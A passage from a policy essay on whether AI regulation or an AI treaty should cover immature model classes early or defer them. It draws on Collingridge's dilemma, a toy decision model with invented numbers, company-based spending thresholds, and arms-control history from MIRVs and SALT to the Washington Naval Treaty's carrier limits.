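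Regulators also have limited capacity. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, including 81 that would exceed 10²⁶, and warned that governments might struggle to enforce their rules on so many. Covering immature classes would add more models and require different specialists, because an expert on chatbots can't necessarily judge a protein model. Cohere similarly warns that compute thresholds could divert safety staff from existing risks.

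A regulator that covers a class too early can lose credibility as well as time. If it stopped harmless robotics research because of a figure it couldn't justify, companies would bring up the mistake whenever it asked for new powers. This damage is hard to estimate, and waiting also puts credibility at risk. A regulator would lose far more public trust if it exempted a class that caused a disaster soon afterward.

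### Collingridge's dilemma

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge argued that people can control a technology most easily when it is new, but don't yet know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

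*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains why little is known early on about a new technology's effects. The technology is still changing, and its effects appear only as companies turn it into products, sell them widely and make them part of economic life. The same process makes later control expensive, which Collingridge called entrenchment. If thousands of factories bought robots that relied on one kind of control model, a government that later banned that kind of model would force them to replace machines and retrain staff.

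Collingridge's dilemma gives reasons both to wait and to act early. He advised preferring decisions that people can correct cheaply if they turn out to be mistaken, and he called the cost of applying the remedy the "control cost". He also wanted societies to keep several technical options open and to be wary of projects with long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the US space shuttle. The largest AI data centres share most of these features, while a small laboratory working on an unfamiliar method has almost none.

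For an immature class, his advice means asking which mistake would be easier to undo. A government that covers a harmless class loses some research but can lift the limit later. If it exempts a dangerous class, someone may release a model that people copy around the world and nobody can recall. This favours early coverage, provided the government can lift the limit, but under the draft treaty either the United States or China could block it from doing so.

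Critics of the dilemma, such as the philosopher Asle Kiran, think it oversimplifies the timing by separating technology too sharply from society and suggesting that control must come either at the start or at the end. Funders, engineers and users influence a technology throughout its development. A government could require reports from world-model developers this year, add tests next year and impose a ceiling only if the results were alarming.

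People also usually know something about a new technology early on. Collingridge himself thought officials could avoid large mistakes by studying similar past decisions, even when they knew little about the technology. The chemists who reversed MegaSyn's goal discovered a serious danger in an afternoon, long before anyone could have drawn a scaling curve for such tools. Waiting doesn't guarantee knowledge, because somebody has to run the tests and publish the results, and a company may prefer to do neither.

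Genus and Stirling make a more political objection, that Collingridge does not explain who counts as affected by a technology or how those people could gain real influence over decisions about it. He paid more attention to the power of experts, describing how Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, so dominated his field that regulators based a safe exposure limit on his findings. The limit proved to be wrong. An immature model class also has few experts, and many of them work for its developers, so an early ceiling could rest on the advice of a few people with a stake in the decision.

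### An illustrative decision model

A small model can show how these considerations trade off. It is only an illustration, and all the numbers in it are invented. It compares covering a class now with deferring until a scheduled review, and uses these quantities:

- p is the chance that the class proves dangerous, and H is the harm it would then do without any rule.
- d is the share of that harm that an early rule would prevent, and d′ is the share that a later rule would prevent.
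- q is the chance that the danger arrives before the review.
- s is the chance that the review fails to act.
- C is the extra cost of covering the class now, including lost research.

Covering now prevents an expected harm of pHd. A deferral prevents harm only if the danger hasn't yet arrived, which has probability 1 − q, and the review then acts, which has probability 1 − s. It therefore prevents pH(1 − q)(1 − s)d′. Covering now is better if the difference is greater than its extra cost:

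pH[d − (1 − q)(1 − s)d′] > C.

Let pH = 20, C = 5 and q = 0.1, in any common unit of cost. The table gives the left side of the formula in five cases. Wherever it is above 5, the government should cover the class now.

| Case | d | d′ | s | Left side | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The review is certain to act | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | Defer |
| The review will probably fail | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 6.4 | Cover now |
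| The review will probably fail, but a later rule would be much better | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 4.2 | Defer |
| The early rule fits badly, and the review will probably fail | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Defer |
| The early rule fits badly, and the review never acts | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 4.0 | Defer |

If the review is certain to act, the only risk in waiting is the one-in-ten chance that the danger arrives before it does. The expected harm would have to be five times as large to justify early coverage. If the review has a 60 per cent chance of failing to act, the same class with the same danger should be covered now. Assuming the rules would be equally good either way, early coverage becomes the better choice when the chance of failure, s, exceeds about 0.44.

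The quality of the later rule matters almost as much. If waiting teaches officials enough to prevent 80 per cent of the harm instead of 50 per cent, deferral is the better choice until s reaches about 0.65. A supporter of deferral therefore needs to show that the review will happen and that somebody will study the class in the meantime, because deferral without research has most of the risks of waiting and few of the benefits.

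The last two cases illustrate Hooker's criticism. If a FLOP limit based on language models would prevent only a fifth of the harm, its losses outweigh its benefits even if the government never gets another chance. In this example, an early rule must prevent more than a quarter of the harm to be worth having at all.

The formula assumes that an early rule stays as written. Suppose instead that the government is as likely to improve an early rule at the review as to introduce a late one. Both choices would then prevent the share d′ if the danger came after a successful review, so d′ drops out and the advantage of covering now becomes pHd[q + (1 − q)s]. In the third case, the left side rises from 4.2 to 6.4, and the government should cover the class now. Better knowledge later is a reason to wait only if the early rule would be hard to change, or would stop researchers from gaining that knowledge.

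C also depends on the type of rule, and is much lower for a reporting duty than for a ban. A reporting duty may therefore be worth imposing even when the review is reliable. It prevents less harm on its own, but the information it produces could improve the later rule and make the review less likely to fail.

None of these quantities is easy to estimate, and a formula is unlikely to settle disagreements about p for world models. But lawmakers can influence s and d′ now, for example by choosing who conducts the review and what developers must report before it. How often past reviews led to action gives some evidence for s.

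### Regulating large developers instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid much of this guesswork by regulating companies instead of models. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They compare this to the regulation of banks and insurers, whose products change quickly. Medicines, which the government approves one at a time, don't usually change after they leave the factory.

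OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model released in September 2024, partly inspired the idea of a law that covers companies rather than individual models. It outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but it almost certainly used too little training compute to fall under California's vetoed SB 1047. Its size would not have mattered under such a company-based law.

The same approach could cover some immature classes without a separate rule for each. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company might regularly report major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in its systems. If its world model unexpectedly became good at planning, the company would have to report that, without anyone first deciding whether the model belonged to a regulated class. They also describe a company with two models, a powerful general one without dangerous biological data and a weaker one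 with it. The two could be dangerous together even if neither was dangerous alone, and a FLOP limit on each model would not account for that combined danger.

A high spending trigger would spare start-ups and let regulators concentrate on the five to ten American firms at the frontier in 2025. It would probably need fewer updates than a compute threshold, since the leading companies change more slowly than their models. A company might try to stay below the trigger by splitting its research among subsidiaries, but courts and banking regulators already have ways to treat related firms as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what the duties would be, which could range from simple disclosure to supervision as strict as that of nuclear power plants.

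Their sample law doesn't fully solve the problem of definition. It counts only research on models meant to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks, and mentions neural networks in particular. A company that spent $900 million on language models and $300 million on a protein model could argue that its covered spending was below $1 billion. Lawmakers could count all AI research instead, but that might bring in drug companies and carmakers that have nothing to do with frontier AI. Bommasani and colleagues warn that company-level thresholds can cover large firms from other industries.

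A harder objection is that a new class may come from a small firm. Bommasani and colleagues consider general company-level thresholds undesirable for this reason, and give DeepSeek as an example of a small developer with a hugely influential model. Measuring AI spending instead of staff numbers would help with companies that have few employees and large budgets, but not with a cheap method. If relay training, the imaginary method described earlier, cut costs a hundredfold, a start-up could spend $10 million, far below the spending trigger, to do what had cost its largest rivals $1 billion.

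Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that their approach could miss dangerous systems built behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer to this problem. They suggest that if only a manageable number of smaller firms could build systems with serious biological risks, the government could write a separate company-based law for them. But they doubt that such work would stay limited to so few developers for long. They would also invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

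Another option is a mixed trigger, which could cover any developer that had trained a single model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP or spent at least $100 million on compute for one. This would cover a new firm that built one very large model. A firm with a small but dangerous model would still escape unless another rule applied to the model itself.

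## What happened when treaties left an immature weapon out?

Deferring a limit works only if governments return to the issue in time, and arms control offers some evidence on whether they do. The United States and the Soviet Union twice had to decide whether to defer a limit during the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT, 1969 to 1979), which dealt with long-range nuclear weapons. In 1972 they froze the number of missile launchers but set no limit on how many warheads a missile could carry. In 1979 they signed a limit on some cruise missiles that was due to expire after two and a half years.

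### One missile, several targets

Multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) are warheads that travel on one missile, then separate in flight and head for different targets. President Lyndon Johnson approved the American programme in January 1965. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) reports that officials justified it as a cheap way to add firepower and as a hedge against Soviet anti-missile defences, which a missile with many warheads could overwhelm.

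MIRVs also made it more tempting to strike first. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in underground silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying a silo. If every missile has one warhead, the attacker can fire all its missiles and destroy only 500 silos. With eight warheads per missile, 250 missiles carry the 2,000 warheads needed to destroy all 1,000 silos, and the attacker has 750 missiles left.

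Potter (1977), in *Coping with MIRV in a MAD World*, traces this argument to a 1962 report by scientists associated with the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research centre, so the main danger had been described a decade before the treaty. Potter thought critics overstated the danger. Submarines are hard to find, and by 1969 they carried almost 30 per cent of American launchers, so a surprise attack could not have disarmed the United States. He argued that land-based MIRVs were destabilising, but that MIRVs on submarines might even make war less likely because more warheads would survive an attack.

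### The short time for a ban

A missile with one warhead can look the same from outside as a missile with several. Herbert Scoville, a former CIA official, told a Senate subcommittee that to tell them apart, an inspector would need to get inside the nose cone, or at least hold something like an X-ray machine close to it. He doubted that either government would accept this. Flight tests were much easier to watch, because radars and ships near the target area could observe the warheads separating. A ban therefore had to stop the tests before either side had run enough of them to trust the weapon.

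An assistant secretary of defense urged his superior to postpone full flight tests of MIRVs until the end of the year in the Defense Department memo *MIRV Testing*, apparently written in the summer of 1968. The delay would have cost the Air Force $5 million to $10 million and the Navy nothing, and both services still expected to have the weapons ready on the original date. He warned that after the tests a ban would need "very intrusive kinds of on-site inspection". A colleague on the research side objected that the United States could negotiate from a stronger position once it had tested. The first test was on 16 August. The Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia later that month kept the arms talks from starting.

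By June 1969, the Air Force had flown seven MIRV tests of its Minuteman missile and had scheduled 21 more over the following year. Gerard Smith, who was to lead the American negotiators, proposed that both countries stop where they were, with no new launchers, no MIRVs and no anti-missile defences. He told President Richard Nixon's advisers that leaving some weapons out would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels", the same loophole argument that was applied to AI more than half a century later.

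Nixon forbade Smith to make the proposal to the Soviets. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, wanted to keep a technological lead while the Soviet Union was building launchers quickly. *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009), an Arms Control Wonk article by the arms-control analyst Michael Krepon, puts the Soviet increase at 200 to 300 missiles a year. Kissinger saw MIRVs as a crucial counterweight to this buildup.

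### The proposals of 1970

*Preferred Limitations in SALT* (Spiers, March 1970) set out the State Department's case for a MIRV ban. Spiers thought a ban on deployment alone would be impossible to verify, so he wanted to ban flight tests too. The test ban would have covered clusters of warheads that could not be aimed separately, since a country might use them to disguise MIRV tests. He also wanted both sides to announce missile tests in advance and hold them on agreed ranges.

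Spiers warned that the American lead would not last. The SS-9, the largest Soviet missile, could lift seven times as much as a Minuteman. Without limits, he expected the Soviet Union to have up to 4,600 warheads by the end of the decade, including 3,300 accurate enough to threaten silos. American plans called for more than 7,000 by 1976. He thought the main obstacle to a deal was that the United States had tested enough to deploy MIRVs with confidence, and the Soviet Union would probably refuse a ban that stopped it from catching up.

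The two governments exchanged proposals in Vienna the next month:

- The United States offered to ban testing and deployment, but not production, and insisted on on-site inspection.
- The Soviet Union offered to ban production and deployment, but not testing, and rejected on-site inspection.

Under the American offer, the United States could have stockpiled a weapon it had already tested, while the Soviet Union could not have finished developing its own. The Soviet offer would have stopped American production and let Soviet engineers continue testing. Neither side accepted the other's offer. The United States deployed its first MIRVs in the middle of the year, according to Potter.

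### Was a ban ever available?

Kissinger's defenders can argue that he gave nothing away, because the Soviets never offered a ban that the United States could verify. The Soviet delegation didn't raise the subject at the exploratory talks in Helsinki in late 1969, and its offer in Vienna left out testing, the only activity that satellites and radars could reliably monitor. Kissinger later complained that the Soviets had ignored American hints about discussing a ban.

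He took the same view at the time. On 1 December 1970, a presidential advisory committee under the lawyer John McCloy wrote to Nixon that recent Soviet tests suggested a real MIRV programme and that "our last chance" to stop it would soon be gone. The committee wanted to add a flight-test ban to the Soviet offer. In his reply, Kissinger (1970) doubted that the Soviets were serious, called their negotiators "extremely coy" and added that Soviet deployment might already have begun.

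He was wrong on that last point by more than three years. Kieninger dates the Soviet Union's first MIRV tests to the summer of 1973 and its first deployments to 1974. The SS-9, whose tests had alarmed the committee, never carried MIRVs in service. So American officials were discussing whether it was too late for a ban before the Soviet Union had tested a MIRV.

The history of the American offer also weakens the defence. Kieninger argues that Nixon and Kissinger included inspections so that the proposal would satisfy Congress but Moscow would be sure to reject it. The Senate had voted 72 to 6 for an immediate halt to the deployment of new strategic weapons. McCloy's committee pointed out that the United States had never proposed a flight-test ban without on-site inspection, which the committee thought would add little. Krepon describes further conditions, including inspections of anti-aircraft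 missile sites and the dismantling of early-warning radars.

Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled Kissinger joking that the Soviets were clever to propose banning something they didn't have. His memoir is not a neutral source, but the joke is consistent with the American documents. We can't know whether Moscow would have accepted Smith's plan in 1969, because the United States never offered it. By the summer of 1970, a ban on tests had become much harder to agree on, since only the Soviets still needed them.

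### What the 1972 freeze allowed

The SALT I Interim Agreement of May 1972 was meant to last five years, until a permanent treaty could replace it. Its text, *1972 SALT I* (1972), bars the United States and the Soviet Union from starting to build more fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July. The United States kept 1,054 and the Soviet Union 1,618, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. Each side could exceed its starting number of submarine launchers, 656 for the United States and 740 for the Soviet Union, only by retiring older launchers. The ABM Treaty, signed at the same summit, limited anti-missile defences.

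Negotiators counted launchers because satellites could see them. According to the Defense Department's official history, the agreement put no limit on MIRVs or warheads, and it allowed the Soviets more launchers because the United States led in both. Kissinger told senators in June that the United States would keep its lead in warheads for the life of the agreement, even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs. That probably proved true over the agreement's five-year term.

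The table covers a longer period. The 1972 warhead figures come from a letter by Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, that Kieninger cites. The Soviet figure presumably includes clusters of warheads that could not be aimed separately. The two countries declared the 1990 figures for START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, which assigned a set number of warheads to each type of missile.

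| Land- and submarine-based long-range missiles | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers in the 1972 freeze | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Warheads, June 1972 | about 5,900 | about 3,700 |
| Launchers, September 1990 | 1,672 | 2,338 |
| Warheads, September 1990 | 8,210 | 9,416 |

The freeze succeeded in limiting launchers, whose number hardly changed in 18 years. But Soviet warheads increased about two and a half times, and the average Soviet launcher went from fewer than two warheads to four. A compute cap could fail to limit reasoning models in much the same way.

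The worst American fears were also exaggerated. Some intelligence analysts projected that the Soviet Union would have as many as 14,000 warheads on land-based missiles by the mid-1980s, but in 1990 it declared about 6,600.

### Who gained, and what it cost to close the gap

The United States had MIRVs in service about four years before the Soviet Union did. After that, the advantage on land began to shift to the Soviets, whose larger missiles could carry more and heavier warheads. In early 1973 Kissinger told a colleague that unlimited Soviet MIRVs would cause "an unbelievable strategic problem". That May he proposed that the Soviets stop testing them on land-based missiles, although the United States had already deployed its own. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, flatly refused. Kissinger said privately that he was embarrassed to put forward such a cynical position.

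Kissinger then tried to limit the number of missiles with MIRVs. According to his account in Time's *The Detente Dilemma*, Brezhnev offered in March 1974 to accept 1,000 for the Soviet Union and 1,100 for the United States. Kissinger held out for a larger advantage and got no agreement. Kieninger writes instead that the talks failed because Brezhnev insisted on equal numbers. That November, Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford agreed on a ceiling of 1,320 each, far above what either country had deployed.

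SALT II, signed in June 1979, partly solved the verification problem by counting a launcher as carrying MIRVs if it was of a type "developed and tested" for missiles with MIRVs, whatever was inside. The treaty limited each side to 1,200 such missiles, 200 more than the Soviet ceiling Brezhnev had offered the United States five years earlier. The Senate never ratified it, although both governments said they would comply, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*.

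START I was the first treaty to set a binding limit on the warheads themselves. The two sides signed it 19 years after the Interim Agreement, and it took effect more than three years later. It allowed each country 4,900 warheads on ballistic missiles, so the United States had to remove about 3,300 from its 1990 total and the Soviet side about 4,500. Both also had to let foreign inspectors check how many warheads selected missiles carried, which was much like the inspections that had seemed impossible in 1970. A 1993 treaty would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles, but it never took effect.

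There were other costs before any warheads were removed from missiles. McCloy's committee had warned that Soviet MIRVs would force the United States to protect or replace its silo-based missiles, which would cost "some tens of billions of dollars". Postponing the tests in 1968 would have cost at most $10 million. The comparison is unfair if the Soviets would have refused a ban anyway, but keeping a ban possible would have cost little.

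Kissinger nearly apologised in December 1974, telling reporters he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully" in 1969 and 1970. In 1979 he told senators that both countries would have been better off without MIRVs. Krepon is sceptical that Kissinger had misunderstood the problem, because he had sent Nixon a memo in July 1970 on the future vulnerability of American silos. The State Department's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970* reports that Winston Lord, one of Kissinger's aides, read another forecast for Nixon that same month and remarked that it made one wonder why the United States would want a SALT agreement at all.

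Calling MIRVs immature at the time of signing is therefore only partly accurate. The Soviet version was untested in 1972, but the American one had been in service for about two years, and American officials had a fairly good idea of what would follow. The treaty left out MIRVs mainly because the United States wanted to keep its lead. The United States and China could use their vetoes in the draft AI treaty for the same purpose.

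Potter argued that, contrary to common belief, a ban was still possible after successful tests, because military commanders trust a missile only if they keep testing it. The US Air Force had launched an average of 43 long-range missiles a year since 1961, and it told Congress that a cut to between five and ten would reduce its confidence in the whole force. Potter suggested banning further tests of land-based missiles with MIRVs, so that both sides would gradually lose faith in them and go back to single warheads. His plan relied only on existing radars, satellites and ships. He expected the armed services to resist giving up weapons that worked, and no government adopted his plan.

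### A temporary limit on cruise missiles

A cruise missile is a pilotless, winged aircraft that carries a warhead through the atmosphere, while a ballistic missile coasts on a high arc after its engines stop. Small jet engines and better guidance made long-range cruise missiles practical in the 1970s, and the United States was well ahead. In early 1975 the SALT negotiators discovered that they disagreed fundamentally about how to treat these weapons, according to Aerospace Corporation (2021). The Soviets wanted strict limits, and the Americans refused to count each missile as a launcher.

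Cruise missiles were even harder to classify than MIRVs. Huisken explains in his monograph on their role in SALT II that nobody could reliably tell a missile's range or type of warhead from its appearance, its flight or its launcher. A short-range anti-ship weapon and a nuclear missile that could reach Moscow might look much the same.

The negotiators put cruise missiles carried by bombers into the main SALT II treaty, which was to last until the end of 1985. They put ground- and sea-launched cruise missiles into a separate, shorter-lived agreement, the State Department's *Protocol to the Treaty Between the United States and the Soviet Union* (1979). It barred both countries from deploying those with a range of more than 600 km before the end of 1981. Flight tests could continue, except of missiles with several independently targetable warheads. The Protocol was stricter about mobile launchers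 for intercontinental missiles, banning both their deployment and missile tests from them.

The United States gave up very little in this bargain by promising not to deploy the ground-launched missile, because it didn't expect to have the missile ready before 1983 and its engineers could keep working on it. The Soviets gained a formal acknowledgement that these missiles belonged in arms control, and time to negotiate a lasting limit. A cap on AI could similarly let developers train and test an immature class of models in monitored facilities but forbid them to release the resulting models.

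The drafters also considered a weapon that didn't exist yet: a long-range cruise missile built without a warhead, called a reconnaissance drone, and armed later. In a common understanding reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, each side stated that it had no plans for such vehicles during the Protocol's term and promised to notify the other well before testing or deploying any. The understanding, which exempted target drones, gave the other government time to object but didn't ban anything.

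### The fear that the limit would stay

American critics of SALT II, and some officials in western Europe, worried that the Protocol's limit would continue past its expiry date. They feared that the Soviets would ask for an extension and that a president who had called the limit harmless might find it hard to refuse. European governments were particularly concerned because they wanted American missiles to balance the new Soviet SS-20s aimed at them. President Jimmy Carter's administration replied that the limit would lapse unless both countries agreed to replace it. The Protocol's text supports that reading, since it gives an end date and no procedure for automatic renewal.

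The Protocol never took effect, so the case provides little evidence about whether temporary limits tend to become permanent. In December 1979 NATO decided to place 464 ground-launched cruise missiles and 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles in Europe, starting in 1983, and offered to negotiate limits in the meantime. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan two weeks later, and Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote on SALT II. The Protocol was to take effect together with the treaty, which never entered into force.

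The first cruise missiles arrived at Greenham Common, an air base in England, in November 1983, after years of mass protests. That month the Soviet delegation walked out of the separate talks on missiles in Europe, which resumed in 1985 as part of wider negotiations.

### How later agreements dealt with cruise missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km, whether conventional or nuclear. The text published by the Los Angeles Times (1987) sorts missiles into range bands, uses flight until fuel exhaustion as a standard for range, and treats every missile of a type alike. A country therefore couldn't escape the ban by claiming that it meant to fly a missile only a short distance.

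By mid-1991 the United States had destroyed 846 missiles under the treaty, including 443 ground-launched cruise missiles, most of them only a few years old. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles, including its SS-20s. Each country also accepted inspectors outside one of its missile plants for up to 13 years.

The gap for ground-launched missiles lasted about six and a half years, counting from the Protocol's intended expiry to June 1988, when the INF Treaty took effect. The missiles had been in Europe for less than five of those years. Supporters of deferral can argue that the gap helped, because the Soviets gave up far more missiles than they would have for a promise not to build something. This is plausible, but Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader in 1985, had his own reasons to cut military spending. If the talks had failed, both sides would have been left with more weapons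 that could strike within minutes.

Sea-launched cruise missiles remained unlimited for longer. The START I negotiators couldn't agree on how to verify a limit, since ships carried both nuclear and conventional versions. In declarations accompanying the treaty in July 1991, each side promised to announce how many nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles with ranges above 600 km it planned to deploy, and to keep that number at or below 880. These were political promises outside the treaty, made almost ten years after the Protocol would have ended.

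Range was again difficult to judge in the next century. The United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, beyond 500 km. Russia replied that the missile could not fly that far. The United States left the INF Treaty in August 2019.

### How far the comparison applies to AI

MIRVs resemble a better training method more than a new model class, because they increased what each permitted launcher could do. Cruise missiles are closer to a model class left out of a limit, because they were a separate technology that could do part of the same work, but they are weaker evidence because the limit on them never took effect.

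Both cases involved two governments that owned all the weapons concerned. They could count the few thousand launchers by satellite and stop a programme with an order from the top. By contrast, many developers of an immature model class are private firms and universities, some of which may be in countries outside the agreement. A government that agrees to a deferral may not know who is working on the class.

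The visibility of tests is an even larger difference. Potter cites research by the analyst Ted Greenwood, who found that the United States could detect every long-range missile fired from a Soviet test site. The first successful MIRV test was therefore a natural trigger for limits, though negotiators failed to use it. AI training gives no such public signal, so evidence that a class of models had matured could arrive late.

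Potter's plan for a ban after deployment would not carry over either. Militaries lose confidence in ageing missiles without new test flights, but a trained model works as well after five years as on its first day. Governments could also withdraw weapons they had deployed, which they can't do with a published model. In September 1991, for example, President George H. W. Bush ordered the Navy to remove nuclear cruise missiles from its ships and attack submarines, and Gorbachev announced similar steps the next month.

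## What happened when treaties covered weapons before they matured?

Governments have also limited weapons that were still new. In 1899 diplomats at The Hague banned bombing from the air, more than four years before the first aeroplane flight. In 1922 five naval powers capped aircraft carriers when only a few existed. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on what to do if someone invented a new kind of missile defence. The drafters had to describe weapons they had barely seen or could only imagine, and those descriptions caused much of the later trouble.

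### Aircraft carriers in 1922

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922, mainly to stop an expensive race in battleships. The treaty also covered aircraft carriers. Britain had finished the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, HMS Argus, only in 1918, and most admirals expected carrier aircraft to scout for battleships, not replace them.

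*Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), held by the British foreign ministry (FCDO), limits each country's total carrier tonnage and separately limits its total tonnage of capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers.

| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) | Carriers as a share of capital ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 26% |
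| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 | 26% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 26% |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | 34% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | 34% |

For the three largest navies, the carrier totals have the same 5:5:3 ratio as the battleship totals. Nobody knew how many carriers a navy needed, so the drafters apparently took the ratio from the older class and scaled down the totals. Copying a FLOP limit from language models to a newer model type would be similar. The borrowed ratio caused little trouble in the 1920s because the carrier totals were far above what anyone had built. According to the US Navy, the countries had used most of their battleship allowances but little of their carrier allowances.

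The drafters also had to decide how to measure a ship's tonnage. Fuel makes a ship much heavier, and the American delegates objected to counting it because their ships needed a lot to cross the Pacific. The treaty therefore counts a ship's weight with its crew, ammunition and stores but without fuel or spare water for the boilers. Drafters of a compute cap have a similar choice about whether to count post-training and inference.

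No carrier could exceed 27,000 tons, which allowed the United States and Britain five full-sized ships each and Japan three. A carrier's guns could not exceed 8 inches in calibre. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, explains that the limits on guns kept a country from building a battleship with a flight deck and calling it a carrier.

The treaty did not limit the aircraft. A committee at the conference had concluded that no limit on the number or type of aeroplanes was practical, partly because an air force could convert civilian ones. Carriers therefore became far more powerful without getting heavier, much as better algorithms increase what a developer can do with a fixed amount of compute. In December 1941, six Japanese carriers sent about 350 aircraft to attack Pearl Harbor. Japan had converted or begun four of those ships while the treaty was in force.

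### Room for experiments

Two provisions allowed for how new carriers were. Article VIII classed every carrier that existed or was under construction on 12 November 1921, the day the conference opened, as "experimental". A country could replace such a ship at any age, whereas it normally had to wait until a carrier was 20 years old. A navy with a poor early design therefore didn't have to keep it until the 1940s. Article VIII exempted these ships only from the age rule, although the US Navy's history describes them as exempt from the carrier limits. Any replacement still had to fit within the country's total limit for carriers.

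Article IX let each country build two carriers of up to 33,000 tons each and save money by converting capital ships it would otherwise have to scrap. The United States converted the battlecruisers Lexington and Saratoga, and Japan converted the Akagi and the Kaga. According to the loophole argument, a cap on one class of weapon pushes resources into another. Here the drafters arranged the transfer themselves, and it helped carriers mature. In a 1929 exercise, the Saratoga left the main fleet and staged a mock air raid on the Panama Canal, which persuaded many American officers that carriers could operate independently of battleships.

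The two American conversions weighed about 36,000 tons each when finished. The US Navy justified the excess with another clause, which let countries add up to 3,000 tons to existing ships for protection against aircraft and submarines.

The ceiling began to affect American designs in the 1930s. The Lexington and the Saratoga took up 66,000 tons of the allowance, leaving

135,000 − 66,000 = 69,000 tons, or five ships of 13,800 tons.

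The US Navy planned its next carrier, the Ranger, at that size. It settled much of the design before it had learned anything from the two large carriers, and the Ranger turned out to be too small and slow. The navy kept it mostly in the Atlantic during the Second World War. After the navy built two larger and more successful ships, less than 15,000 tons of its treaty allowance remained, so designers saved weight on the Wasp by cutting its armour and underwater protection. A Japanese submarine torpedoed and sank it in 1942. A bigger ship might have sunk too, but the treaty made the Wasp weaker than its designers wanted.

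These drawbacks were modest for a limit that five governments had set with almost no experience of carriers. The ceiling was high, early carriers that turned out badly could be replaced, and the treaty had an end date. Japan gave notice in December 1934, so the treaty lapsed two years later. A second London naval treaty, signed in 1936 without Japan, dropped the national totals and, according to a text at the National Library of New Zealand, limited each carrier to 23,000 tons.

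### The 10,000-ton gap

The Washington treaty defined an aircraft carrier as a warship of more than 10,000 tons built "for the specific and exclusive purpose of carrying aircraft". A 9,900-ton ship that carried only aircraft was therefore not legally a carrier. The treaty grouped it with cruisers and other smaller warships, and limited their size and guns but not their numbers.

The drafters could have foreseen the problem. Japan had launched the Hosho, a carrier of about 7,500 tons, in November 1921. The US Navy's history lists it among the experimental carriers, though on a strict reading of the treaty it was too light to count as a carrier.

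Japan had a good reason to use the gap, because it had declared the Akagi and the Kaga at 26,900 tons each, which left 27,200 tons of its allowance, enough for only one more full-sized ship. In November 1929 it began building the Ryujo, which its designers planned at about 8,000 tons so that it wouldn't count against the allowance. If the definition had stayed the same, Japan could have built as many such ships as it could afford.

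Five months later, Article 3 of the London Naval Treaty of April 1930 closed the gap by redefining a carrier as any surface warship built exclusively to carry aircraft, "whatever its displacement". The Ryujo and the Hosho now counted toward Japan's carrier tonnage limit, which left Japan only about 12,000 tons for new carriers.

The Ryujo also turned out badly as a ship. Its planned 24 aircraft seemed too few, so the Japanese navy added a second hangar during construction to fit 48. This made the ship top-heavy, and shipyards had to rebuild it twice in the mid-1930s. A developer who designs a model to stay under a legal threshold might get a similarly awkward result, though software is much easier to redesign.

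The gap lasted eight years and led to only one ship, partly because the governments met regularly. Article XXI of the Washington treaty required a conference on "possible technical and scientific developments" eight years after the treaty took effect, which meant 1931 at the earliest. Disputes over cruisers brought the governments to London sooner, in January 1930. Warships are also slow to build and hard to hide. The Ryujo took more than three years to finish, far longer than an AI training run usually takes.

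The London treaty closed this gap but opened another. It allowed each country to fit flight decks on up to a quarter of its cruiser tonnage without counting those ships as carriers. The US Navy drew up plans for such ships in the early 1930s but never built one.

### The race in cruisers

Cruisers were a mature class of ship, but they show what can happen when a treaty limits the size of each unit but not how many are built. The Washington treaty allowed warships other than capital ships and carriers to weigh up to 10,000 tons each and carry guns of up to 8 inches. These limits were slightly above the size of Britain's newest large cruisers, which weighed just under 10,000 tons and had 7.5-inch guns.

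All five countries soon treated the treaty's 10,000-ton limit on cruisers as a target and built up to it. The US Navy began its first such ship, the Pensacola, in 1926. Most earlier cruisers had been much smaller, but a navy with 7,000-ton ships now had to expect to meet 10,000-ton ones. The treaty had also stopped most battleship construction, which freed money and shipyards for other work.

The governments knew about the gap. At Washington, France refused a small allowance of submarines, and the negotiators gave up on limiting the total tonnage of smaller warships. When France ratified the treaty in 1923, it declared that the ratios for battleships and carriers could not extend to other kinds of ship. Talks at Geneva in 1927 failed because Britain wanted many small cruisers to protect its trade routes, while the United States preferred fewer, larger ones.

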